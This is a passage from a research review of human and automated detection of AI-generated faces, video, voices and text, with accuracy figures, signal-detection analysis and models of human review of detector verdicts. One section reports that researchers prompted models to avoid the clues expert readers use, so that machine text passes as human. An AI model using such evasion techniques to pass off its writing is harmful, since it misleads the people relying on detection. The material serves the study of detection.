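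The detectors also did badly, unlike those in the face study. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best gave a random synthetic clip a higher score than a random real one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people's judgments follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, their hit rate and false-alarm rate correspond to about 71% on this measure. People and the best detector were therefore about equally good, and neither was good enough to rely on.

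Other tests of recent video give similar results. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists correctly identified 44.5% of fake clips and 66.9% of real ones. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that reviewers were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer.

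How a clip was made can matter more than its age. The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those made from a written description. The study used just six clips of each kind, so the gap may partly reflect the particular clips. Participants also often mistook real nature footage for AI.

### Voices and political speeches

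Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked 529 people to pick out synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Listeners who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips. Neither replaying a clip nor spending longer on the task helped. Listeners mentioned the same features, such as pauses and intonation, whether they were right or wrong.

A second group heard the same sentence twice, once from the real speaker and once from the synthesiser, and picked out the fake 86% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, and under signal detection theory the first group's ability would give about 78% on this task. The remaining eight points probably come from the direct comparison. Mai and colleagues point out that in practice a listener would rarely have a genuine recording of the same words.

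The detectors in this study did either much better or much worse than people, depending on their training data. Those trained on the same speaker and synthesiser as the test clips separated real from fake perfectly. Those trained on other recordings often called real speech fake, and they rated a fake clip as more likely to be fake than a real one only 25% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have worked better.

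Mai and colleagues used a synthesiser that was already dated in 2023. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. When people compared a clone with a recording of the real person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. So a bank employee who checks a caller against an earlier recording is likely to accept a good clone.

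People do better with speakers they know well. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) presented speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, as text, sound, picture or some combination. Accuracy was 57% with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with sound and picture. How the politicians spoke therefore helped people much more than what they said.

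These first fakes used voice actors. In a later experiment, people caught 83% of the improved fakes with an actor's voice, but only 72% of those with a cloned voice. They judged 86% of the real speeches to be real. Even the fakes with cloned voices were easier to catch than most of the generated videos of strangers, though the speeches differ from those videos in many ways besides the speaker's fame.

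### Calling things real, and suspicion after a warning

The table shows sensitivity and bias calculated from the rates these studies report. A positive bias means a tendency to call things real. The figures are approximate because they pool people of differing ability.

| Study | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | StyleGAN2 faces | 31% | 33% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
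| *Reality Perception Gap* | Manipulated video | 45% | 33% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Face-swap video | 50% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Generated video of speakers | 53% | 24% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mai and colleagues | Speech | 73% | 32% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Groh and colleagues | Politicians with cloned voices | 72% | 14% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2025 portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

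The bias toward "real" is strongest where people are least able to tell real media from synthetic. The StyleGAN2 faces were judged real slightly more often than the photographs. Cloned voices don't seem to have reached this point. In Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners didn't find cloned voices more human than real ones.

All of these participants knew that some items were fake, and people who don't know that may not notice a deepfake at all. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise, one of which was a high-quality deepfake for some participants. Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips.

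A third group learned in advance that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% of them picked out just the deepfake. Everyone else flagged at least one genuine clip, and nearly half of the group chose more than one video. Participants had to classify all five clips correctly to succeed, so the result sounds worse than it is. Someone who judged each clip separately and was right 74% of the time would succeed in about 22% of attempts. Errors compound in the same way for a reviewer who has to clear a whole folder of evidence.

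Mai and colleagues likewise think their listeners rejected so many real recordings partly because the instructions had put them on guard. A reviewer under a confirm rule sees only flagged items, so they are always on guard and may reject more authentic items than the participants in these tests did.

How often fakes appear may matter less than whether people are warned about them. Groh and colleagues showed some people a set in which 20% of speeches were fabricated and others a set with 80%, and found no significant difference in how well the two groups told real speeches from fabricated ones. This seems to conflict with the ID-checking experiment in *You shall not pass*, where people missed more of whichever kind was rare. One possible reason is that Groh's participants saw only 20 speeches and got no feedback until the end, so they had little chance to learn how common the fakes were.

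### Confidence

A person's confidence may be too high on average, which an organisation could correct by subtracting a fixed amount. It may also be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which no correction can fix. The second problem matters more when combining judges' answers, because giving more weight to confident answers only helps if they are more likely to be right.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found that its 110 participants were overconfident when judging two sets of 40 videos. Their confidence averaged 77.6% on the first set and 76.7% on the second, but their accuracy was 65.6% and 63.8%. More confident people did somewhat better on the first set, with a correlation of 0.36, but the correlation on the second was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Lewis and colleagues found that people's confidence in their ability was unrelated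 to whether they picked out the deepfake.

Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy for portraits. These results suggest that confidence is most informative on material that people can judge fairly well. But they all compare one person with another, and an organisation deciding which of a reviewer's answers to trust needs to know whether that reviewer is more often right when more confident.

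Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 two real and two fake videos of public figures, and asked them to judge whether each was real and rate their confidence. People were right on 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, but their average confidence was practically the same, at 3.57 out of 5 for real videos and 3.56 for fakes.

Chen and Goh also measured calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.32 for fakes and 0.24 for real videos, where zero is perfect. These values are probably too high, because each person judged only two videos of each kind. A person's accuracy on two videos can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even someone who is rightly 75% confident will appear miscalibrated.

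The speech results are more hopeful. Listeners scored about 70% at ranking fake clips above real ones when their answers counted only as "real" or "fake". The score rose to between 74% and 76% when Mai and colleagues also used the listeners' confidence ratings, so the ratings carried a little information about which answers were right.

The "confidence" scores that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report don't measure how sure their students were. The scores averaged 6.77 out of 10 for real faces and 4.11 for fake ones, but the researchers calculated both from a single rating between fake and real, and reversed the scale for the fakes. Without the reversal, the students gave fake faces an average of 6.89 towards "real", so they doubted the fakes no more than the photographs.

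Overconfidence also matters outside organisations. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links overconfidence in judging AI-generated videos to a greater intention to share them.

### Training and feedback

Diel and colleagues put accuracy at 65.1% in studies that used some method to improve it, about ten points above the general average. But some of these methods involve help from AI, so the figure doesn't show what people can learn to do alone. Both this figure and the 62.2% that Stockner and colleagues report for faces also come from comparisons between different studies.

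Brief exposure to examples does little to improve detection. Mai and colleagues played five synthetic clips to half of their listeners beforehand, which raised a score based on accuracy and confidence by just under four points. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Pavão saw little improvement among people who repeated the image test.

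Guo and colleagues catalogued the visible flaws in 500 generated faces and made short training videos about them, with practice questions. Some participants learned about all five generators, and others only about the one whose faces they would judge. The table gives accuracy on single images before and after training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% to 68% | 58% to 68% |
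| StyleGAN3 | 65% to 72% | 65% to 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% to 77% | 70% to 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% to 81% | 89% to 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% to 76% | 82% to 94% |

General training made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion faces, because they rejected more of the real photographs while still catching nearly all of the fakes. It also caused more false alarms among people who judged StyleGAN3 or GPT-5 faces. Specific training did not increase false alarms, but it is hard for an organisation to use because a reviewer seldom knows which generator a suspect image would have come from. Where fakes are rare, extra false alarms could easily outweigh the extra fakes caught.

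Five months later, 342 of the participants returned, and Guo and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in any group. With about 34 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate decline. This is still better evidence than the field had before, because none of the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed had followed up with participants.

Feedback on individual items also helps, but less than one would expect. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video, then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second, although participants could have scored 100% by remembering the answers.

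The averages combine gains and losses. On the first set, people corrected 44% of their earlier mistakes but got 18% of their earlier right answers wrong. On the second, the figures were 51% and 20%. Hashmi and colleagues suggest that people may have second-guessed themselves or confused one video with another, but they didn't test these explanations. They also didn't test people on new videos, so people may have improved because they remembered the videos rather than because they got better at judging them.

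People improved almost entirely by catching more fakes. The share of fakes they missed fell from 49% to 39% on the first set and from 53% to 39% on the second, while false alarms barely changed. They became better at telling real videos from fakes (signal detection sensitivity rose from about 0.7 to 1.0 on the first set and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the second) and less biased towards answering "real" on both sets.

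### Where a person could add something to a detector

People do best on recent portraits, but software has improved too. Kim and colleagues gave the same images to 19 general-purpose AI models. The best models from June 2026 scored about 87%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also flagged 23% of the real photographs as AI. Sensitivity was 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.4 for people in their twenties.

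These models are therefore about 1.3 and 1.4 times as sensitive as a young adult. That is close to the limit beyond which, in Steyvers and colleagues' model, a human paired with a machine did worse than two machines. A young reviewer is just about close enough to be useful, provided that human and machine errors overlap as little on portraits as they did on the distorted photographs. Among people in their sixties, accuracy falls to 66%, a sensitivity of about 0.8, so the best model is four times as sensitive as the reviewer.

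Kim and colleagues stress that people were balanced between calling portraits real and calling them AI, while most models leaned one way. People could therefore be useful for clearing the models' false alarms. If a typical person in their twenties checked the portraits Fable 5 flagged, and their errors were independent of the model's, accuracy would rise from 89% to about 93%. But moving the model's cut-off to the midpoint would in theory give 96% without a reviewer. The balance among people is also an average, so any one reviewer may lean heavily in either direction.

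Adding a person makes more sense for newly generated video, because the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested were no better than people. The gain would still be limited. Two unbiased judges with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.8 would each be right about 65% of the time, and combining their judgments ideally would raise that to about 71%, even if their errors were independent. A detector trained on the same generators could completely change the comparison between detectors and people, as it did for speech.

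People seem most likely to improve detection when they know the speaker well and the material is unlike what the detector was trained on. A viewer who has listened to a politician for years can compare a clip with how that politician usually sounds, which a general detector cannot do. Barrington and colleagues' results suggest that a short reference recording is a poor substitute for this familiarity.

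Individual differences matter as much as the medium. On Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' videos, the best student ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real clip 98% of the time, and the worst did so 35% of the time. Luck alone would not produce such a wide spread on 70 clips. Analytical thinking, mood and skill with technology were related to performance, but together with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, they explained only about 10% of the differences. An organisation would learn more from testing candidates on items with known answers than from asking about their background or confidence. It would need to test them more than once, because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed each clip only once and could not check whether the best students were consistent.

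## How well people recognise machine-written text

Diel and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 52% for text, the lowest for any medium. Some readers, however, are right more than nine times in ten. This seems to come from practice using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in their own writing and editing.

### Early experiments

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages from stories, news articles and recipes. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but only 49.9% of the time with its successor, GPT-3. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new readers. The best was three practice passages with the answers explained, which raised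 accuracy to about 55%, though the gain was not significant in any single genre. Readers mostly mentioned spelling, grammar and style when explaining their judgements, and they sometimes disagreed about whether the same feature showed that the author was a human or a machine.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a profile 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for right answers nor telling them the answer after each profile made much difference.

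The profiles did contain usable clues. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group only whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive. When a profile was classed as machine-written if at least one in three raters said yes, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the author directly. Those people took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in human writing. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles with features that people associate with human authors, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the human-written profiles.

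In one study, readers did worse than chance at telling real poems from machine-written ones. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reports that 46.6% of the answers were right, and that readers judged the imitations to be human-written more often than the real poems. With so many answers, bad luck cannot explain a score below 50%, so readers must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

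Tests of ordinary readers still give similar results. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, even when the model was small and freely available. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left few human-written ones for comparison, and the models were several years old.

### Readers who write with language models

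Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles of up to about 1,000 words were written by a person or a machine. Of the 300 articles, 150 came from American newspapers and magazines, and 150 were written by a model to match their headlines. The articles were split into five batches of 60, each using a different model or method: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to sound human. To write those instructions, the researchers paid the best readers to list the clues they used, then told the model to avoid them.

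Four of the freelancers either had never used language models or did not use them for writing. They judged only the first batch, where they caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, regularly used models for writing or editing and judged all 300 articles. The table compares these experts with several detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero and the free program Binoculars.

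| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Mistakes in 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 99.3% | 0% | 1 |
| Pangram, version for humanised text | 99.3% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Pangram, standard version | 98.0% | 2.0% | 6 |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 12 |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 13 |
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 15 |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 23 |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 36 |
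| Binoculars | 66.7% | 1.3% | 52 |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 64 |

The experts' majority vote made the fewest mistakes, with one to Pangram's five, but that difference is small enough to be luck. No expert working alone matched Pangram. Individually, the experts averaged 28 mistakes, an accuracy of about 91%, and three of the five beat GPTZero.

Good readers were only slightly more confident than bad ones. On the first batch, the four inexperienced readers performed close to chance but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, while the experts were right about 95% of the time and averaged 4.39.

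Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 people who research or work with language models, each in their native language. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages. In most tests, however, they saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to say which was which. A reviewer usually has to judge a single text, and under signal detection theory, someone who is right 87.6% of the time on pairs would be right about 79% of the time on single texts. Many datasets also had just one reader, so a low score could reflect either the material or the person.

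### What experienced readers notice

Russell and colleagues asked for a written explanation of every judgment. Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, for example lists of exactly three items or the pattern "not only ... but also". Other clues were flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every source sounds like the article itself. One expert noticed that invented people tended to have the same names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. The experts also observed that human journalists keep writing "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

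Inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, expected humans to write more grammatically than machines, and blamed AI for any neutral tone. Customers reviewing books on Amazon sometimes confuse quality with origin in a similar way, using "AI-generated" simply to mean generic or shallow, as Dibia (2026) found in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*

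The readers in Wang and colleagues' study relied more on content. Human texts had more specific names, dates and figures, and more of the cultural and religious detail that a native speaker would expect. They also varied more in length, structure and mood.

These clues may help explain why experience helps so much with text. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day eventually sees thousands of examples they know to be machine-written. Few people get such practice with generated faces. Habits of wording are also easy to name, remember and look for again, while a generated face may have just one small flaw, in a different place each time.

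Longer texts also give a reader more chances to find clues that a machine wrote them. Suppose one paragraph gives a reader a sensitivity of 0.5, enough to be right 60% of the time. If each paragraph provided independent evidence, four would raise sensitivity to 1 and accuracy to 69%, and sixteen would raise them to 2 and 84%. The real gain is smaller because paragraphs in the same article tend to repeat the same clues.

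The patterns in machine-written text seem to carry over from one model to another better than the flaws in generated faces do. Three experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles. A fourth, who relied heavily on a mental list of words typical of ChatGPT, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. With faces, Guo and colleagues' general training lowered accuracy on one generator.

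The evidence doesn't yet show that generated faces are harder to learn to recognise than generated text. Russell and colleagues' experts had used models regularly at work, whereas the research on faces mostly tested training that lasted minutes, though Guo and colleagues' training on a single generator still worked well. People who spent months generating portraits might become as good at recognising generated faces as these experts were at recognising generated text.

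### Is experience really the reason?

Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly by how well they performed. One member of the original group of five did well, so the researchers recruited ten more people who often used language models and had edited their output. Five of the ten passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those then got at least 90% of the first batch right. Six of the ten did not qualify, so hiring people with the right background would not have been enough.

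The experts still averaged about 90% on the 240 articles they judged after qualifying, so their accuracy was not just a result of how they were selected. This shows that some experienced people are very good at recognising machine-written text, but experience may not be the reason. Most of the experts were professional editors or writers, who may read more closely than others to begin with. Two people in the inexperienced group also wrote for a living and did badly, as did a person who used models every day but not for writing. These comparisons suggest that experience of writing with models helps more than experience of either writing or models alone, but they rest on three people.

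Other studies provide some evidence that experience helps people recognise machine-written text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites a test by Silva and colleagues in which members of journal editorial boards found it hard to tell human papers from AI papers, but those who had used language models did better. In the article's own experiment, members of the Japanese public struggled to judge texts by seven models, although statistical measures of style separated the same texts.

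Subject knowledge seems to matter less. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts in medicine and in the humanities both recognised ChatGPT's essays, mainly by their style. In a study cited by *LLM or Human?* (2026), reviewers in human-computer interaction judged abstracts from their own field and did not do significantly better than chance.

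### Genre, length and newer models

The kind of text can matter as much as the reader. Wang and colleagues' readers were 98% to 100% accurate on answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site, but only 50.7% accurate on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on short tweets in Arabic dialects. A single person judged each of the last two sets, so other experts might do better. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it.

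People can sometimes recognise short machine-written texts well. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein and colleagues (2024) tested about 200 ordinary readers on text by GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues report that those readers were right on 57% of news items but 78% of social media comments. Early chatbots may have been bad at imitating online arguments. Similarly, in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognised 96% of the specialists' answers and 70% of the chatbots'. But in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people read short messages of encouragement for a weight-loss programme and mistook half of the AI-written ones for human. Someone who recognises machine-written essays may therefore fail to recognise machine-written product reviews.

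Experience with older models may not carry over to newer ones. Russell and colleagues' experts had not seen output from a reasoning model like o1-pro, which appeared during the study. Their average hit rate fell from 95% on paraphrased GPT-4o articles to 79% on o1-pro articles, and to 74% on o1-pro articles written to sound human. Almost the whole drop came from Expert 3, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and detected 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. The other four experts still averaged about 95% and 93% on the two sets. Any expert who relies on the wrong clue could fail in the same way when a new model arrives, and there was no sign of the problem in Expert 3's first three batches.

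The newest model in that test dates from late 2024, so the results may not hold for 2026 models. Instructions can already remove some of the clues. When Wang and colleagues told models how machine writing differed from human writing, the difference narrowed or disappeared in more than half of the cases, though the models still had trouble with cultural detail and variety.

Many people who use AI don't try to hide it, which makes reviewers look better at detecting it than they would against someone who did. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 80% of the survey respondents whom human raters suspected of using AI had also failed automated checks. The raters and the checks disagreed about 17 people. The article attributes the raters' success largely to respondents not trying to avoid detection.

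Software has also improved since Russell and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4o classified the articles using a guide to the experts' clues. It caught at most 78% of the AI-written articles, with an 11% false-alarm rate, and only about 3% of the humanised ones. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol can identify a text's human or AI author from that text alone, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). An expert who could have improved on a chatbot's verdict in 2025 may no longer be able to.

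### Writing that is part human and part machine

All the results so far concern texts written wholly by a person or wholly by a machine. Many real documents mix the two, and rules often distinguish between kinds of machine help. A journal might allow an author to use a chatbot to correct spelling but not to write the argument.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, used GPT-4o to make four new versions of each of 30 introductions to articles about medical simulation: one lightly edited, one heavily edited, one written from a list of the author's points, and one written from the title alone. Five specialists in the field were asked which of the five kinds, including the original, they were reading. They were right 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

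Choosing among five similar categories is difficult, but the specialists also did badly at the easiest distinction, between fully human and fully AI text. When a text was one of these and they labelled it as one of these, they chose the right label in only 8 of 31 cases. Like the readers of poetry, they may have taken polished prose as a sign of a human author. Cheng and colleagues had not chosen them for experience with language models, so people with that experience, like Russell and colleagues' experts, might do better.

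Detector scores matched the differences much more closely. On average, the free tool ZeroGPT put the AI share at 7% for the original texts, 20% after light editing, 43% after heavy editing and about 90% for both kinds of text that GPT-4o had written. Grammarly's detector, however, gave the texts written from a title alone an average of only 50%. Cheng and colleagues had also left out a tool that failed a pilot test on human text.

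People also have trouble finding where a text switches from human to AI writing. In an older experiment cited in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025), readers of passages with one such switch found the exact point in 23.4% of cases. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges chose the more human of two texts by writers who all had access to a chatbot. The judges' choices did not depend on how much of the chatbot's wording the writers had copied.

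Editing also weakens detectors, so people and software may struggle with the same documents. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that human editing hurts detection more than changing the model does. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), three classifiers separated human writing from fully AI-generated text with at least 93% accuracy, but were between 70% and 93% accurate when AI had only edited the human writing. People may be able to help in some cases. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had models assemble stories mostly from passages in human-written books, and human readers flagged more of these stories than Pangram did.

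### How the choice of reviewer changes the result

Suppose a university applies a confirm rule to the invented batch described at the start, in which the detector flagged 16 machine-written essays and 8 honest ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, a reviewer with the average hit and false-alarm rates of Russell and colleagues' experts would confirm about 14 of the 16 correct flags and probably none or one of the 8 false ones. The share of correct accusations would rise from 67% to about 97%. One of the inexperienced readers would confirm about nine correct flags and four false ones, so about seven of the flagged machine-written essays would get through and only 69% of accusations would be correct.

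In advised review, even an expert can lower accuracy if the detector is good enough. If readers took advice at the average rates Berger and colleagues found, the average expert would lower Pangram's accuracy from 98% to about 93%, and an inexperienced reader would lower it to about 68%. Only a reader who is right almost 98% of the time alone would improve on Pangram, and none of the five experts was that accurate. With GPTZero, which was right on 92% of the articles, the average expert would make no difference and the best expert would raise accuracy to about 96%. These experts might be better than most people at recognising a wrong verdict, but Russell and colleagues did not show them any.

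A majority vote of five experts keeps one person's blind spot from deciding the verdict, but it is slow and expensive. Each expert read 8 to 12 articles an hour at about $2.82 per article, so a verdict from all five cost roughly $14. A university could afford that for a misconduct hearing, but a platform could not for every post.

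## Experiments in which people are shown a detector's verdict

People who see a detector's verdict usually judge synthetic media better than people who don't. But when the detector is good, they seldom do as well as the detector alone, mainly because they reject many of its correct verdicts. They also abandon some of their own correct answers when the detector is wrong.

### Deepfake videos and a misleading baseline

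*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 9,492 people on a public website. Of these, 304 were a paid sample matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and the rest found the site themselves. Participants watched ten-second clips from the DeepFake Detection Challenge and knew that half were deepfakes. After each clip, they set a slider anywhere between certain that it was real and certain that it was fake. The site then showed them the winning detector's estimate of the probability that the clip was a deepfake, and let them move the slider again. The paid participants typically took 22 seconds over the first answer and 3 seconds over the second.

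These participants were right 66% of the time before they saw the detector's prediction and 73% afterwards. The detector was right on 65% of the challenge's full test set of 4,000 videos, but on 80% of the 50 videos that Groh and colleagues drew from that set at random and showed to people. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a later study of how deepfakes spread on networks, lists 66% for people, 65% for the machine and 73% for the two together, and concludes that cooperation gives the best accuracy. But the 65% is the detector's score on the full test set. On the videos that people watched, the detector's advice produced augmentation without synergy, because advised participants scored 7 points higher than people alone and 7 points lower than the detector.

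Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same data and give the detector's accuracy as 78%. They included four extra clips of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which changed the detector's score from 40 out of 50 to 42 out of 54.

Even a score of 80% understates the detector's accuracy. Groh and colleagues' results for each video show that it was wrong on only three of the 50. On another seven it gave a probability of exactly 50%, which the researchers counted as a failure. Tossing a coin for those seven would have raised its expected score to 87%. The same rule lowered the human participants' scores, but they chose the midpoint only 5% of the time, compared with 14% for the detector.

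In the first experiment that Groh and colleagues report, people saw a deepfake next to the original and picked out the fake. Of those who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the detector, whose score was given as the same 65%. However, the detector scored that 65% on single clips from the other collection, which is a harder task.

### Individuals and crowds

Groh and colleagues say in their abstract that participants who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. This is true of a crowd's averaged answers but not of the average individual.

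The crowd's answer for each video was the average of everyone's slider positions. Without advice, the paid crowd was right on 76% of the videos and the crowd of website visitors on 80%. The crowd of visitors who judged at least ten videos was right on 86%. These visitors were presumably keener, since they had chosen to continue.

Groh and colleagues also compared how well the crowd and the detector ranked fakes above real clips. The detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random real clip 95.7% of the time, and the crowd did so 93.6% of the time without seeing the detector's predictions. Once people had seen the predictions, their averaged answers beat both at every false-alarm rate. With only 50 videos, a few clips could account for a difference of this size.

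Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A wrong prediction from the detector also sways only some members of a crowd, so the average can stay on the right side of the midpoint. But the paid participants provided dozens of judgments for each clip, and few newsrooms or banks could ask that many people about every suspect item. For an organisation with one reviewer, the relevant comparison is 73% with 80%.

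### When the prediction was wrong

After seeing the prediction, people moved the slider in 24% of cases and changed their answer in 12%. If the 12% includes changes in both directions, a net gain of 7 points means that about 9 or 10 answers in every 100 went from wrong to right and 2 or 3 from right to wrong.

On the 40 videos where the detector was right, seeing its prediction raised people's accuracy by an average of 10.4 points. On the other ten, it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, and people did worse on eight of them. The average loss was probably small because the detector's prediction for seven of these ten videos was 50%, which gave people no reason to change their answers, although it may have made some of them less sure of a correct one.

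The detector's confident mistakes reduced people's accuracy much more. It gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being a deepfake, and the share of people who called the video fake fell from 56% to 34% after they saw this. For a fake Putin video, which the detector put at 8%, the share fell from 70% to 55%. So at least about two in five of the people who were right about Kim changed their answer, as did at least one in five of those who were right about Putin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because it had learned from face swaps, whereas these fakes altered the lips. People also had evidence that the detector lacked, since they could consider whether Kim speaks English or would say such a thing.

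Among the main 50 videos, the largest drop in people's accuracy was 18 points, on a very blurry deepfake that the detector gave a 28% chance of being fake. Groh and colleagues think people may have deferred to the detector because they could see so little themselves. If so, reviewers rely on it most when an item is hard, and hard items are often hard for the detector too.

### Verdicts and heat maps on generated faces

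In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people the areas of a face that a detector relied on. They had 1,260 people each judge 18 faces alone and then 18 new faces with help from a detector. Another 300 people took part in follow-up tests. Each set of 18 contained six real faces and twelve made by six generators. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each face and draw around the areas that led to their decision.

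One group saw a sentence giving the detector's verdict, another saw a heat map, and a third saw both. The heat map showed the parts of a picture that most influenced a neural network in red, and the rest in shades down to blue. Unlike in the video experiment, people saw this information before they gave any answer.

People were about 56% accurate alone. When shown only the verdict, they were 59% or 61% accurate, depending on which of two kinds of detector produced it. When shown the heat map, with or without the verdict, they stayed at about 56%. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement with verdicts, because the people shown heat maps were also judging their second set of faces and didn't improve.

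The heat map seems to have cancelled the benefit of the verdict by making people trust the detector too much. People who saw both agreed with the detector more often than people who saw only the verdict, but they were right less often. Boyd and colleagues suggest that knowing both the verdict and where the detector focused made people more confident in the detector. That extra confidence was misplaced because these detectors were right only about 50% and 60% of the time.

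A heat map also gives people little they can use, because it shows where the network found something but not what it found. A reviewer who sees a red patch around the eyes still has to work out what is wrong with them. Participants in this study already concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth, whether they were right or wrong. One kind of detector was trained on human markings and produced heat maps closer to the areas people chose themselves, but those maps didn't help either.

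People shown the verdicts did slightly better than both the detectors and people alone, because the detectors were so weak. This counts as synergy, but a gain of one to three points isn't much use when both people and detectors perform poorly. A detector with 50% accuracy can still help, because two-thirds of the faces were synthetic and 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean guessing. For example, a detector that caught a quarter of the fakes and never flagged a real face would score 50%, and its rare flags would always be right.

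### A detector that is nearly always right

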